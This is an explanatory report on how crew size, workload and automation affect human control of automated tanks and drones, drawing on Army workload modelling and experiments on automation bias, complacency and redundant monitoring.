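# Crew Size and Human Oversight of Highly Automated Military Vehicles

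## What does it mean for a crew to keep control of an automated vehicle?

Highly automated military vehicles are tanks, aircraft and other armed machines in which automation does some of the work people once did by hand, such as loading a gun, steering, flying or searching for targets. The crew are the people who operate or supervise the vehicle, either from inside it or remotely, but not troops it only carries. As machines take over tasks, armed forces can cut crews, and designers have to decide by how much. A smaller crew allows a smaller, lighter vehicle with fewer people at risk, but it also leaves fewer people to watch, decide and recover when something goes wrong.

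*Crew Performance Requirements for Emerging Armor Weapons Systems* (Campbell, Taylor and Campbell, 1982), a study for the US Army, lists the gains from a smaller crew as a lower silhouette, lower fuel use, cheaper production and training, easier transport by air and perhaps more vehicles in the field. The losses are harder to measure. The same researchers had nine crews, three of each size, run through the routine checks that come before a tank moves off. Four-man crews took 22 minutes on average, while three-man and two-man crews both took 38. The four-man crews did not find more of the serious faults, but three crews of each size are too few to settle whether larger crews are more thorough.

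Combat experience has usually favoured larger crews. Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot*, a 2020 article on US Army plans for a two-soldier fighting vehicle, traces this preference to 1940. Small crews were easily overwhelmed in battle, so armies assigned one person to the path ahead, another to the current target, and a third to everything else.

### Who does what in a tank and in a drone

US tanks carry four people. Their duties in the table come from the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-20.15* (2012), the manual for tank platoons. The Army has since replaced that edition with one that adds material on drones, which Payne (2025) describes in *Forging the Thunderbolt's Foundation*. The last column combines automatic loading, which the test vehicle in the 1982 study already had, with the functions that Breaking Defense describes.

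| Position | Main duties | What automation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Directs movement, watches the surroundings, confirms that a target is hostile, orders fire | Scan several cameras at once and alert the crew to possible threats |
| Gunner | Searches for targets, aims and fires the main gun, stands in for the commander | Recognise likely targets and point the gun at them |
| Loader | Loads the gun, looks after ammunition and radios, watches the rear and the sky | Load the gun |
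| Driver | Moves and stops the tank, finds covered routes, keeps its place in the formation | Follow waypoints, detect obstacles, avoid collisions |

In an engagement, crew members depend on one another's work. In a U.S. Marine Corps account of one crew, the driver brings the tank into position and the loader chambers a round, then the gunner aims the cannon at the target and waits for the command to fire. At the time of the 2020 article, the U.S. Army still required a human to make the decision to fire, even when the machine had found the target and aimed the gun.

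The loader's position is the one designers remove most readily, but the loader does more than load the gun. In a version of the U.S. Army manual *Tank Platoon* that considers what an autoloader would change, the gunner takes over care of the ammunition and the commander does more of the watching for aircraft and anti-tank missiles. That watch has since become more important. According to Task & Purpose's *The Army has a novel solution to its drone problem*, the 2025 manual calls for an "air guard" on every vehicle, probably the loader, who looks and listens for drones, if possible with engines off and headgear removed. If an autoloader replaces the loader, another crew member or another machine has to keep this watch.

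The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft divides the work differently. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, has a crew of two on the ground. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission. The other crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. For most missions, a crew at the forward airfield handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States controls the rest of the flight by satellite. Bentley (2022), in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, explains that if communications fail, the aircraft can fly itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control.

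### Control as four steps

A crew has control of an automated vehicle when it can notice what the machine is doing, understand it, decide how to respond, and change the machine's behaviour in time. A crew that lacks any one of these abilities does not have control. For example, if a tank's automated sight marks a civilian truck as a target and swings the gun towards it, the crew must be able to notice the movement, recognise the mistake, decide to intervene, and stop the gun in time.

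Someone first has to notice the marker, which is easy when there is little else on the screen. An operator who is steering round a ditch or has thirty markers on the display may miss it, and then their knowledge of trucks will not help.

The operator has to understand the marker as well as see it. The marker shows that the sensor picture matches patterns the software treats as military, but not who is in the truck. To judge it, the operator needs some idea of how often the sight wrongly marks a vehicle as military, and preferably a second source, such as an ordinary camera view or a radio report from troops nearby. This is harder when the software keeps learning in the field, because last month's experience may be a poor guide to what the sight will do today. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026), an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, uses a similar hypothetical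 case, in which an adaptive weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

The crew must then decide whether to fire. The Army's 2012 manual requires every tank commander to confirm that a target is hostile before issuing a fire command. This decision takes authority as well as judgement, because a gunner who doubts the marker but cannot call off the engagement has to persuade someone who can.

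Finally the operator has to act, and soon enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sight allows ten seconds between marking the truck and firing. An operator who takes four seconds to notice, four to understand, two to decide and one to press the stop control needs eleven. The gun fires on the truck, although a human watched throughout and reached the right decision. In general, control requires

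*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the time before the machine does something that nobody can undo. Automation can work on both sides of this inequality. A display that puts the camera picture beside the marker shortens the left side, while a gun that aims and fires faster shortens the right.

### In the loop and on the loop

Designers can set the machine to wait for a human decision (a human in the loop) or to act unless somebody stops it (a human on the loop). If the operator is a second late, the truck is unharmed under the first setting and destroyed under the second. But if the truck is hostile and about to shoot, the second setting is safer for the crew, who may be killed while the machine waits.

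The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the US military's versions of these terms. "In the loop" covers weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected, and "on the loop" covers those that operators can monitor and halt. A weapon is "out of the loop" if it selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. "In the loop" includes even some "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch. The human has made a decision, but if the operator learns that the truck is civilian while the missile is in the air, the fourth step may no longer be available.

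One vehicle can also combine the settings. A tank may brake for an obstacle unless the driver overrides it, but wait for a human before it fires, which puts its crew on the loop for driving and in the loop for shooting. A single label for the whole vehicle hides this difference. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticized writers and officials in July 2026 for routinely conflating the terms. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people cite such a rule.

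Both labels describe who is supposed to do what, but not whether the person can do it. Human Rights Watch (2013) classed some weapons with a human nominally on the loop as fully autonomous, arguing that the supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop. By that standard, the ten-second sight is fully autonomous for any operator who needs more than ten seconds.

A crew's supervision can also weaken when no one monitors the system over its service life. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. This monitoring is a different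 job from watching the system in combat, but if no one tells operators that a sight has become less accurate, they will struggle to understand what its markers mean.

### What a second person is for

People who argue for a second crew member may have different jobs in mind for that person. The most familiar is sharing the work, so that one person drives while another aims. This lowers each person's workload, meaning the demand that concurrent tasks place on sight, hearing, thought and movement. The vehicle in the 1982 study had a sight designed to let the commander pass a target to the gunner or driver and search for the next one while a colleague fired. But when crew members share the work, each sees only part of what is going on and has to hear the rest from someone else.

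Crew members check each other's work when they examine the same thing. If the gunner finds a truck and the commander looks at it too, either can catch the other's mistake, provided both can see the truck and have a few seconds to spare. A driver watching the road shares the work with the gunner but does not check what is in the gunsight, so a two-person crew may have no check on the decision to fire.

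Finally, a crew member can stand by to replace another. The Army expects tank crew members to train in one another's positions, and the gunner takes over from the commander when necessary. As well as training, the replacement needs to be able to reach the controls. Campbell and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of 22 armoured vehicles, nearly all of them light and with crews of three or fewer. They found duplicate controls for engaging targets on eight and duplicate driving controls on only two, though the descriptions often left such details out. The Swedish S-tank, which had a crew of three, was an early exception to the usual layout. One of the armour writers they reviewed held that a single person could operate it in an emergency.

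Checking and standing by are both forms of human redundancy, which gives two or more people the same task so that one can catch or replace the other's failure. Sharing is closer to the opposite, because it gives them different tasks. An army that counts only crew members can easily miss this distinction. In *Why Tanks Need 4 Crew Members, Not 3*, Creed (2018), a career armour officer, argues that a fourth soldier can keep watch while others sleep, help replace a track, and allow the crew to carry on after losing a member. He adds that a crew can load a gun by hand without engine or turret power, but he finds it hard to imagine how they would work around a broken autoloader. This is an experienced officer's opinion, without measurements, but it considers failures that a comparison of normal operation would miss.

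### Three arrangements and four failures

An automated vehicle can be under the control of one operator, two humans, or a human–AI pair. A lone operator runs the vehicle with whatever automation it has. Two humans can divide the tasks or check each other. In a human–AI pair, an automated system shares or cross-checks the tasks of a crew. The line between a lone operator and a human–AI pair is not sharp. An autoloader or a simple autopilot is equipment, while a system that monitors the left side as the human watches the right, or warns the human against aiming at a friendly vehicle, does the work of a crew member. The "virtual crewmember" in the Army's 2020 plans was to support two soldiers, so that scheme belongs with the two-human crews.

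Campbell and colleagues concluded that crew size can be judged only in relation to a vehicle's design and mission. During their trials with a two-man crew, for example, the driver needed outside help to reverse out of a firing position because he could not see behind him. A rear television camera might have done that one task as well as another person, but the test vehicle lacked the one its designers had planned for.

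The best crew arrangement also depends on which failure is the main concern. If it is the loss of a crew member, few safeguards are better than a second trained person with their own set of controls. A lone operator has no replacement, and an AI partner can take over only the tasks it can do by itself. The Reaper's lost-communications routine, for example, preserves the aircraft but suspends the mission. However, having only one occupant limits casualties to one, and a remote crew keeps everyone out of the vehicle.

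If the concern is wrongful use of force, control depends on whether someone has the information, time and authority to refuse it. A second crew member adds little if that person is busy driving, and whether the gun needs permission to fire may matter more than the size of the crew. If the concern is undetected error, catching it requires a check that does not fail in the same way as the thing it checks. Two people looking at the same marker on the same screen may both believe it when it is wrong, and an AI that reviews its own sight's output through the same camera has the same weakness.

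An overloaded crew has too much work, and either another crew member or an AI can take on some of it. Both also add work, because the crew has to talk to a human colleague or monitor an AI. In 2020 the general in charge of the US Army's armoured vehicle programmes expected automation to relieve a two-soldier crew, but an industry source told Breaking Defense that two people would be overwhelmed by decisions "no matter how much AI is added".

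## How much can one operator handle?

Whether automation can relieve a small crew depends largely on which tasks one person has to do at the same time. Designers can estimate this before building the vehicle. The US Army does so with the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), a program developed by the Army Research Laboratory.

IMPRINT is based on multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed. According to the theory, people have limited capacities for seeing, hearing, thinking and moving, and two tasks interfere most when they compete for the same capacity. A driver can usually steer while listening to the radio, but steering while reading a map is much harder because both require vision.

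### How IMPRINT calculates workload

*Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) describes the procedure. An analyst divides a mission into tasks that last seconds, minutes or hours. For each task, the analyst enters who performs it, how long it takes, and which tasks come before and after it. Because people's speed varies, the program draws each task's length from a range instead of using a single figure.

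The analyst then rates each task for visual, auditory, cognitive and motor demand. Each scale runs from 0 to 7, with a description for every value. On the visual scale, noticing that an image has appeared scores 1.0, reading a symbol 5.9, and scanning or searching 7.0.

As the simulated mission runs, the program adds up the ratings of all the tasks a person is doing at once, separately for each resource:

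*W*(*r*, *t*) = sum of *a*(*k*, *r*) over every task *k* under way at time *t*,

where *a*(*k*, *r*) is the rating of task *k* for resource *r*. Although no single task can score more than 7, the total can.

The example below is a soldier who drives and searches for targets at the same time. The ratings come from Mitchell's original scales, but the choice of description for each task is illustrative.

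| Task | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5.4 (track or follow) | 0 | 1.0 (automatic) | 2.6 (continuous adjustment) |
| Searching for targets | 7.0 (scan or search) | 0 | 3.7 (recognise a signal) | 2.6 (continuous adjustment) |
| Both at once | 12.4 | 0 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

If the analyst sets the limit for each resource at 7, the program flags only a visual overload. The soldier's hands and hearing have spare capacity. A radio message would add 4.9 to the auditory total and nothing to the visual total. Giving either task to a colleague or a machine would reduce the visual total to 7.0 or less, provided the soldier did not then have to watch the machine do it.

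A more detailed version of the program adds penalties for conflicting tasks. The analyst gives each pair of demands a conflict value between 0 and 1. *Using IMPRINT to Translate Human Performance into System and Mission Effectiveness* (Mitchell and Samms, 2009) reproduces guidance in which two visual searches score 0.7 to 0.9, while searching and listening score 0.2 to 0.4.

The analyst also decides what an overloaded person does. The person may put off or drop the new task, interrupt the old one, or hand a task to a colleague or to automation. By default, overload has no effect and the person carries on with every task, so an analyst who keeps this setting will see the overload on a graph but no harm to the mission.

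### A gunner who also runs a robot

An IMPRINT analysis from 2005 looked at a planned tank whose three-soldier crew would also have to operate an unmanned ground vehicle. The gunner was overloaded least often and so seemed the best person to operate the robot. In some runs, however, the simulated gunner stopped looking for targets while handling the robot, and was consistently overloaded when steering it by remote control.

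The Army Research Laboratory tested these predictions in three simulator experiments. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports the third, which also examined the effect of errors by the gunner's automated target aid. The participants were 24 university students, not soldiers. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes through a simulated area with ten enemy targets and ten civilians. They had to engage the enemies, report the civilians, use a robot to find other targets, and answer a spoken question every 33 seconds.

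The participant's work with the robot changed from drive to drive. In the easiest condition, the robot drove itself and the participant only watched its video. In the semi-autonomous condition, it still drove itself, but the participant had to examine still images, mark targets on a map and send reports. In the remote-control condition, the participant had to steer the robot as well.

The aid signalled the direction of enemies with a red dot on the screen and a vibration on a belt. It never flagged civilians. Half the participants had a version that raised too many alarms and half had one that raised too few, but both versions were right in 60 per cent of cases. The false-alarm-prone version flagged all ten enemies and gave eight false alarms. The miss-prone version flagged two of the ten enemies and gave no false alarms.

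| Average score (%) | False-alarm-prone: watch video | Semi-autonomous | Remote control | Miss-prone: watch video | Semi-autonomous | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies detected | 78 | 55 | 64 | 61 | 53 | 50 |
| Civilians detected | 33 | 44 | 32 | 58 | 47 | 41 |
| Robot's targets detected | 91 | 64 | 77 | 91 | 74 | 64 |
| Questions answered correctly | 80 | 77 | 78 | 87 | 81 | 81 |

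Participants found significantly more enemies when they only had to watch the robot's video than when they drove it by remote control or used the semi-autonomous robot. A robot that drove itself was therefore little help to the gunner if the gunner still had to examine the pictures it sent. Participants did, however, rate remote control the most demanding, with an average workload score of 78, against 70 for the semi-autonomous robot and 61 for watching video.

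Which kind of error was worse depended on how well participants thought they could focus and switch their attention, as rated in a questionnaire beforehand. Those who rated themselves highly did better with the miss-prone aid. They did not trust it to find everything, so they searched on their own and found more enemies than it flagged. With the false-alarm-prone aid, they seem to have ignored many alarms, including correct ones.

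Participants with low ratings showed the opposite pattern. They followed the false-alarm-prone aid closely, which worked because it flagged every enemy. With the miss-prone aid, they apparently waited for alarms that it failed to give. Adjusting a target aid to give fewer false alarms may therefore help some gunners but hinder others.

The experiment had no condition without an aid and none with gunnery alone, so it cannot show whether a 60 per cent reliable aid is better than no aid, or how much running the robot reduced the gunner's performance overall. A research review that Chen and Terrence cite put the break-even point at about 70 per cent reliability, below which people did worse with an aid than without one. The first experiment in the series did include gunnery alone, and participants detected significantly fewer targets once they also had to run the robot.

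In the second experiment the aid was reliable, and participants using it found more enemies but noticed fewer of the civilians, whom the aid did not flag. For a crew worried about wrongful use of force, missing civilians may matter more than finding more enemies, because an operator who sees the enemies but not the civilians beside them has a poor basis for deciding whether to fire.

### When automation leaves too little to do

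Too little work also causes problems. Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, describe the usual picture of workload and performance as an upside-down U, in which people do badly when workload is very low or very high. Automation that drives, searches and aims reliably can take an operator from having too much to do to having too little.

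*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) is the classic evidence that people watching for rare events miss more of them as time passes. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. The task was easy, so the decline came from having to keep watching for something that rarely happened.

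Supervising automation is different because the operator usually has other tasks and good reason to expect the machine to work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people carried out two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to monitor caught failures efficiently in both cases, which suggests that complacency is a particular danger for a lone operator with several jobs.

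An operator who notices a failure still has to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. If they had had ten seconds to respond, as with the gunsight in the earlier example, some would have been in time and others far too late. Besides taking the controls, an operator who has not been following events has to work out where the vehicle is, what it was doing and why it stopped, and may act quickly but wrongly.

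### Automation bias

Operators can also fail while awake, attentive and looking at the right screen. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or stop checking it, even when other evidence shows it is wrong. As a result, an operator may miss a threat because the aid did not flag it, or attack a civilian truck because the aid flagged it as a threat.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in a simple flight simulation. Students watched gauges, and some also had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The gauges were always correct, but the aid was occasionally wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed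 it about two-thirds of the time.

The participants were students with little at stake, and a trained gunner may do better. But a gunner has less reliable information, because combat seldom provides a gauge that is always correct. The gunner's second source may be a blurred camera picture or a ten-minute-old radio report.

High workload probably makes the bias worse. Chen and Terrence cite earlier research in which people relied more on automation as their tasks increased. In their own data, participants with low attention ratings also seemed to rely more on the miss-prone aid as the robot task became more demanding, but only 12 people used that aid and the trend was not statistically significant. If the trend is real, operators check the aid least when they are busiest. A commander can't find the problem by asking operators how much they trust the aid, because participants with high and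 low attention ratings reported similar trust but used it quite differently.

### Why average workload misleads

An operator who is idle for most of an hour can still be overloaded in the minute that decides the outcome. In an invented example, someone supervising an automated vehicle has a total workload of 4 for 59 minutes and 50 for one minute. The average is just under 5, which makes the job look very easy against the analyst's overload limit of 40, but the operator exceeds that limit at the only time when the vehicle needs them. A person supervising several vehicles has the same problem when two need help at once.

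In Mitchell and Samms's example, a tank driver's workload peaks at 200 while the tank is moving and falls to 31 when it is stationary and the driver is only looking for threats. The midpoint of 115.5 describes neither situation. Mitchell also warns that the overall scores are ordinal, meaning they can rank moments by how demanding they are but do not measure amounts of work. A score of 200 is not necessarily twice the work of 100, so even a correctly calculated average has no clear meaning.

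A long quiet period can make a sudden burst of work harder to handle, because the operator may have lost track of events and have to catch up as new tasks arrive. A sudden drop in activity can also be risky. *Comprehensive Modeling and Evaluation of Workload in Driving Simulation* (Aygun and Scheutz, 2026) cites a 1986 study in which a sudden drop in information harmed visual performance more than a sudden rise. A crew that relaxes after an engagement may therefore be slow to see the next threat.

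Judging workload by its peaks instead of its average requires a limit on how high a peak can be, and researchers have not agreed on one. Army analysts have used limits of 7, 40 and 60 at different times. The driver and searcher in the worked example have a combined total of 22.3 across all four resources, which is far above 7 and well below 40.

The Army Research Laboratory changed its method because a single workload limit was hard to defend to engineers. Its analysts now divide a mission into segments, such as moving to the start line or engaging the enemy, and use a model of the existing tank to set a separate limit for each crew member in each segment. They can then tell whether a new design is more demanding than the current one. The comparison is practical, but it assumes that the current crew can handle its workload. A proposal to reduce the crew needs further evidence, because the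 remaining members will have jobs that nobody in the existing tank performs.

### Do better displays solve the problem?

The case for smaller crews now depends heavily on displays. The US Army was already considering a smaller tank crew in 1991. The general who expected automation to relieve a two-soldier crew told Breaking Defense that the technology was not ready then, but argued that all-round cameras, wide screens and automated target recognition had since changed that. Soldiers no longer have to look through periscopes or put their heads out of the hatch.

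Display design affects an operator's workload. In *The Effect of Audio and Tactile Cues on Soldier Decision Making* (Savick, Elliott and colleagues, 2008), ten soldiers searched for and fired at targets in a computer game while simulated robots called for help at intervals. The calls came as a signal on a screen, a sound from a particular direction, or a vibration on a belt. Soldiers responded significantly faster to the vibration and rated it the least demanding. This fits multiple resource theory, because the game already occupied their eyes but not their sense of touch.

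The directional sound should have helped for the same reason, but soldiers responded no faster to it than to the visual signal and rated it the most demanding of all. Theory alone is therefore a poor guide to which display will work, and the best choice may vary from person to person. In the gunner and robot experiment, people with weaker spatial skills preferred the visual cue to the vibration, although they had to look away from the scene to see it.

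A vibrating belt makes an alert easier to notice, but it does not make the alert correct or help the operator decide whether the truck is hostile. Similarly, all-round cameras improve safety by letting a soldier see in every direction from under armour, but someone or something still has to examine the pictures. A human doing this is scanning, the most demanding activity on IMPRINT's visual scale. If software does the scanning, the operator has less to look at but must supervise the software, with the risks of complacency and bias.

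Kennedy (2005), in *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions*, similarly criticized the US Army's plans for an earlier family of vehicles, arguing that its approach to automation changed soldiers' work, often in unintended ways, rather than relieving them of tasks. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the general's. Good displays can relieve an overloaded sense and help operators notice things faster, but they have not been shown to replace a person who also understands and decides.

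### What models cannot establish

IMPRINT has influenced Army decisions. Mitchell and Samms modelled four ways of dividing the work in a future tank and reported in 2009 that analysts considered a two-soldier crew "high risk", and the Army changed its crew requirement. The model was useful because analysts could identify the problem before there was a vehicle to test, but its results depend on what they put in.

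The ratings are one source of uncertainty. Aygun and Scheutz used the same kind of scales in a driving simulator and gave ordinary driving a visual demand of zero, rising to 4.4 when the driver follows another car. If driving scores zero in the worked example, the visual total falls from 12.4 to 7.0 and the overload disappears, even though the soldier's job has not changed. They also report that drivers' pupils widened as the calculated workload rose, which would independently support the method, but they plot this comparison for one of the 82 participants in the dataset, and pupils also respond to light and emotion.

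Assumptions about performance can matter even more. In the 2009 analysis, a gunner who watches for threats while monitoring a robot loses 90 per cent of accuracy on one of the two tasks. This figure is a penalty built into the model, not a measurement. Mitchell and Samms reasoned from it that such a gunner might miss nine threats in ten, that the enemy might therefore hit and destroy the tank nine times in ten, and that the tank's chance of survival would be 10 per cent.

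The simulator results look less severe. With the miss-prone aid, which flagged only two of the ten enemies, Chen and Terrence's participants still found five or six on average while running the robot. They therefore found an average of at least three of the other eight without the aid's help. Results from students in a simulator cannot establish the true figure for a tank crew, but they are a reason to treat the survival estimate as a warning about a dangerous combination of tasks rather than as a forecast.

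Mitchell's evidence for the model comes from two laboratory experiments. Its predictions correlated with the workload participants reported, and the differences it predicted between conditions matched those in their performance. She called the analysis preliminary. The evidence supports using IMPRINT to compare designs and find the busiest moments, but it does not show how often a crew will miss a threat or whether two people will help or hinder each other. Mitchell noted that a team's performance is more than the sum of its members' and that the program included no theory of how teams handle several tasks.

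Tests with people can fill some of these gaps. *A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) describes one that the Army designed to check IMPRINT's predictions. Six soldiers formed two three-person crews in a simulation. At intervals, the researchers paused the simulation, asked the soldiers to rate their workload from 1 to 5, and tested whether they knew what was going on, for example how many buildings the platoon's robot had entered. They also recorded two soldiers' brain and heart activity.

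Such a test can reveal a crew that feels in control but has lost track of events. Frequent pauses are less suited to studying boredom, because each one makes the operator more alert. A field trial of whether one person can supervise a reliable machine would need long quiet periods, failures without warning, and soldiers as tired as they would be on operations.

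## Does a second human catch more errors?

Engineers often protect a machine against failure by fitting two of the same part. The case for a second crew member rests on the same reasoning. If two people each independently miss 10 per cent of faults, both will miss only 1 per cent of them (0.1 × 0.1). A third such person would reduce this to 0.1 per cent.

The calculation works for two pumps because neither pump affects how the other runs. Crew members know about each other, and that may change how each of them works. They also tend to look at the same screen, listen to the same radio and learn from the same instructors, so whatever misleads one may well mislead the other.

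### How dependence changes the arithmetic

Dependence is the degree to which one checker's failure makes the other's failure more likely. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human reliability, written for nuclear power plants, gives a formula for each level of dependence. An analyst chooses the level, and its formula gives the chance that the second person misses a fault the first has missed. In the table, *N* is the second person's ordinary miss rate, here 10 per cent.

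| Dependence | Second person misses what the first missed | Both miss the fault | Individual miss rate at which a pair only equals one diligent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* = 10% | 1% | 32% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 = 14.5% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 = 22.9% | 2.3% | 27% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 = 55% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Complete | 1 = 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even at high dependence, the pair misses about half as many faults as one person would, though this is much less than the tenfold improvement expected if their errors were independent. The formulas also set a minimum failure rate for the second person. At moderate dependence, someone who almost never makes a mistake alone would still miss one in seven of the faults a colleague missed. The dependence levels are rules of thumb that analysts assign by judgement, so the percentages show how much dependence can matter but do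 not predict a particular crew's performance.

Two crew members can miss the same things even when both are working hard. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) found that the monitoring pilot's gaze tended to parallel the other pilot's instead of complementing it. When both pilots look at the same instrument, neither is watching the other instruments. Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring may have resulted from parallel monitoring. Similarly, a tank commander and gunner who both watch the automated sight's latest marker would both neglect everything the sight has not marked.

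Each person may also become less careful because someone else is checking, a separate problem covered in the last column of the table. Suppose that an operator misses 10 per cent of faults when alone but 32 per cent when someone else is also checking. Even if their errors are independent, two such people together miss about 10 per cent (0.32 × 0.32), so the army is paying for a second person without catching any more faults. If their errors are dependent, a smaller increase in each person's miss rate cancels the gain. At high dependence, a rise from 10 to 17 per cent is enough.

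### Two people watching the same automation

This loss of effort, which psychologists call social loafing, occurs when people share responsibility for a task. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes earlier research in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. But the presence of other people often makes people perform better, particularly at familiar tasks, and a co-pilot might keep a pilot alert.

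Skitka's group tested whether a second person catches more errors, using the flight simulation that had revealed automation bias in students working alone. In the new experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. Over four simulated flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six recommendations that contradicted the gauges. As in the earlier experiment, the gauges were always right.

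In a crew, the pilot kept the aircraft on target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the gauges and did two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, with no significant difference between crews and individuals on either measure. If a lone student misses about 31 per cent of the unannounced events, two students working independently should both miss only about 10 per cent, or roughly 0.6 of the six. An experiment with 48 crews would probably have detected a difference that large.

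In the experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, showing participants the word "Verify" beside every recommendation also had no effect, nor did telling them that they must check each one. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the wrong recommendations they followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. Training can apparently make people more suspicious of a machine's recommendations, but it is harder to get them to look for problems when there is no alert.

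In a companion experiment at NASA, two-person crews of professional pilots, rather than students, made these errors too. No pilots worked alone, so the results can't show whether the crews made fewer errors than a single pilot would. Skitka's experiment can't show whether loafing was the cause, because nobody recorded how often each person looked at the gauges. The co-pilots may have slacked off, been too busy with the arithmetic, or noticed problems without managing to tell the pilot in time.

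Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin solved this problem by making people click to see the evidence. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 2016 experiment in which 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings, and the computer recorded each click.

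Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others did the first two alone but shared the checking with a partner at the next workstation, whom they could neither see nor talk to. The experimenters told these pairs that only their combined performance would count. They had the automation make no mistakes during the session so that participants would come to trust it as they would a reliable machine.

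| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 |
| Each member of a pair | 85 |
| Either member of the pair | 125 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less often than people working alone. Each pair together covered slightly more diagnoses than a lone participant, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest gain, so it is weak evidence that pairs are no better, though stronger evidence that each member of a pair does less.

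The pairs seem to have lost coverage because both members checked less often, not because they skipped the same diagnoses. Two people who each checked as often as the lone participants, and chose their checks independently, would have covered about 137 diagnoses. At the lower rate that pair members actually checked, independent choices would have covered about 120, which is close to the 125 the pairs managed.

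The pairs had a clear lead in the first two four-minute periods, but that lead then nearly disappeared, as lone participants checked slightly more often and pair members slightly less. A short demonstration could therefore make a two-person crew look better than it would be after several hours on watch. Asking the crew would not reveal the problem either, since pair members reported about as much motivation and sense of accountability as people working alone.

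People can loaf in this way without being lazy. One diligent person can check a diagnosis completely, so a second check usually adds nothing, and people with other work to do may reasonably put their effort where they think it matters. But if both crew members reason this way, the diagnosis may go unchecked.

### What individual feedback changes

The Berlin group's later work counted the failures people found as well as the checks they made. In two experiments, Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared two kinds of pairs with people working alone. Members of some pairs believed only the team's result would matter, while the others expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

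Pair members who did not expect individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. Pair members who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

A loss of 25 per cent is close to the break-even point in the earlier arithmetic. If a lone operator finds 90 per cent of failures and each member of a pair finds a quarter fewer, each finds 67.5 per cent. Assuming their misses are independent, the two together find 89.4 per cent, slightly less than the lone operator. But if the lone operator finds only 50 per cent, the same loss leaves each member of the pair finding 37.5 per cent, and together they find 61 per cent. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of a second person where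 a single person is already good at the job.

For a vehicle crew, the nearest equivalent to individual feedback would be a record of which evidence each person examined before agreeing to an engagement. Instructors could review it with the gunner and the commander separately. Such a record would be easy to add on a vehicle that already stores its sensor data. However, the Berlin experiments did not involve soldiers or combat. A record also can't show whether a commander who opened the camera picture thought about it.

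Many military checks happen in sequence, as when a commander confirms a gunner's target. Each person has a reason to relax, since the gunner knows the commander will look and the commander knows the gunner already has. The commander also hears the gunner's answer before examining the evidence, which probably makes their judgments less independent. To reduce this problem, the commander could look at the picture before hearing the gunner's interpretation, but a crew under fire may not have time.

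### Why two people did better with a rescue robot

Research on rescue robots seems to contradict this. Murphy and Burke studied small robots that searched rubble, using data from nine realistic field exercises and three real disasters, including the World Trade Center attack. In *Up from the Rubble* they report that two operators working together were "nine times more likely to find a victim". They argue that the main difficulty is understanding what is going on around the robot, and that better automatic navigation would not remove it.

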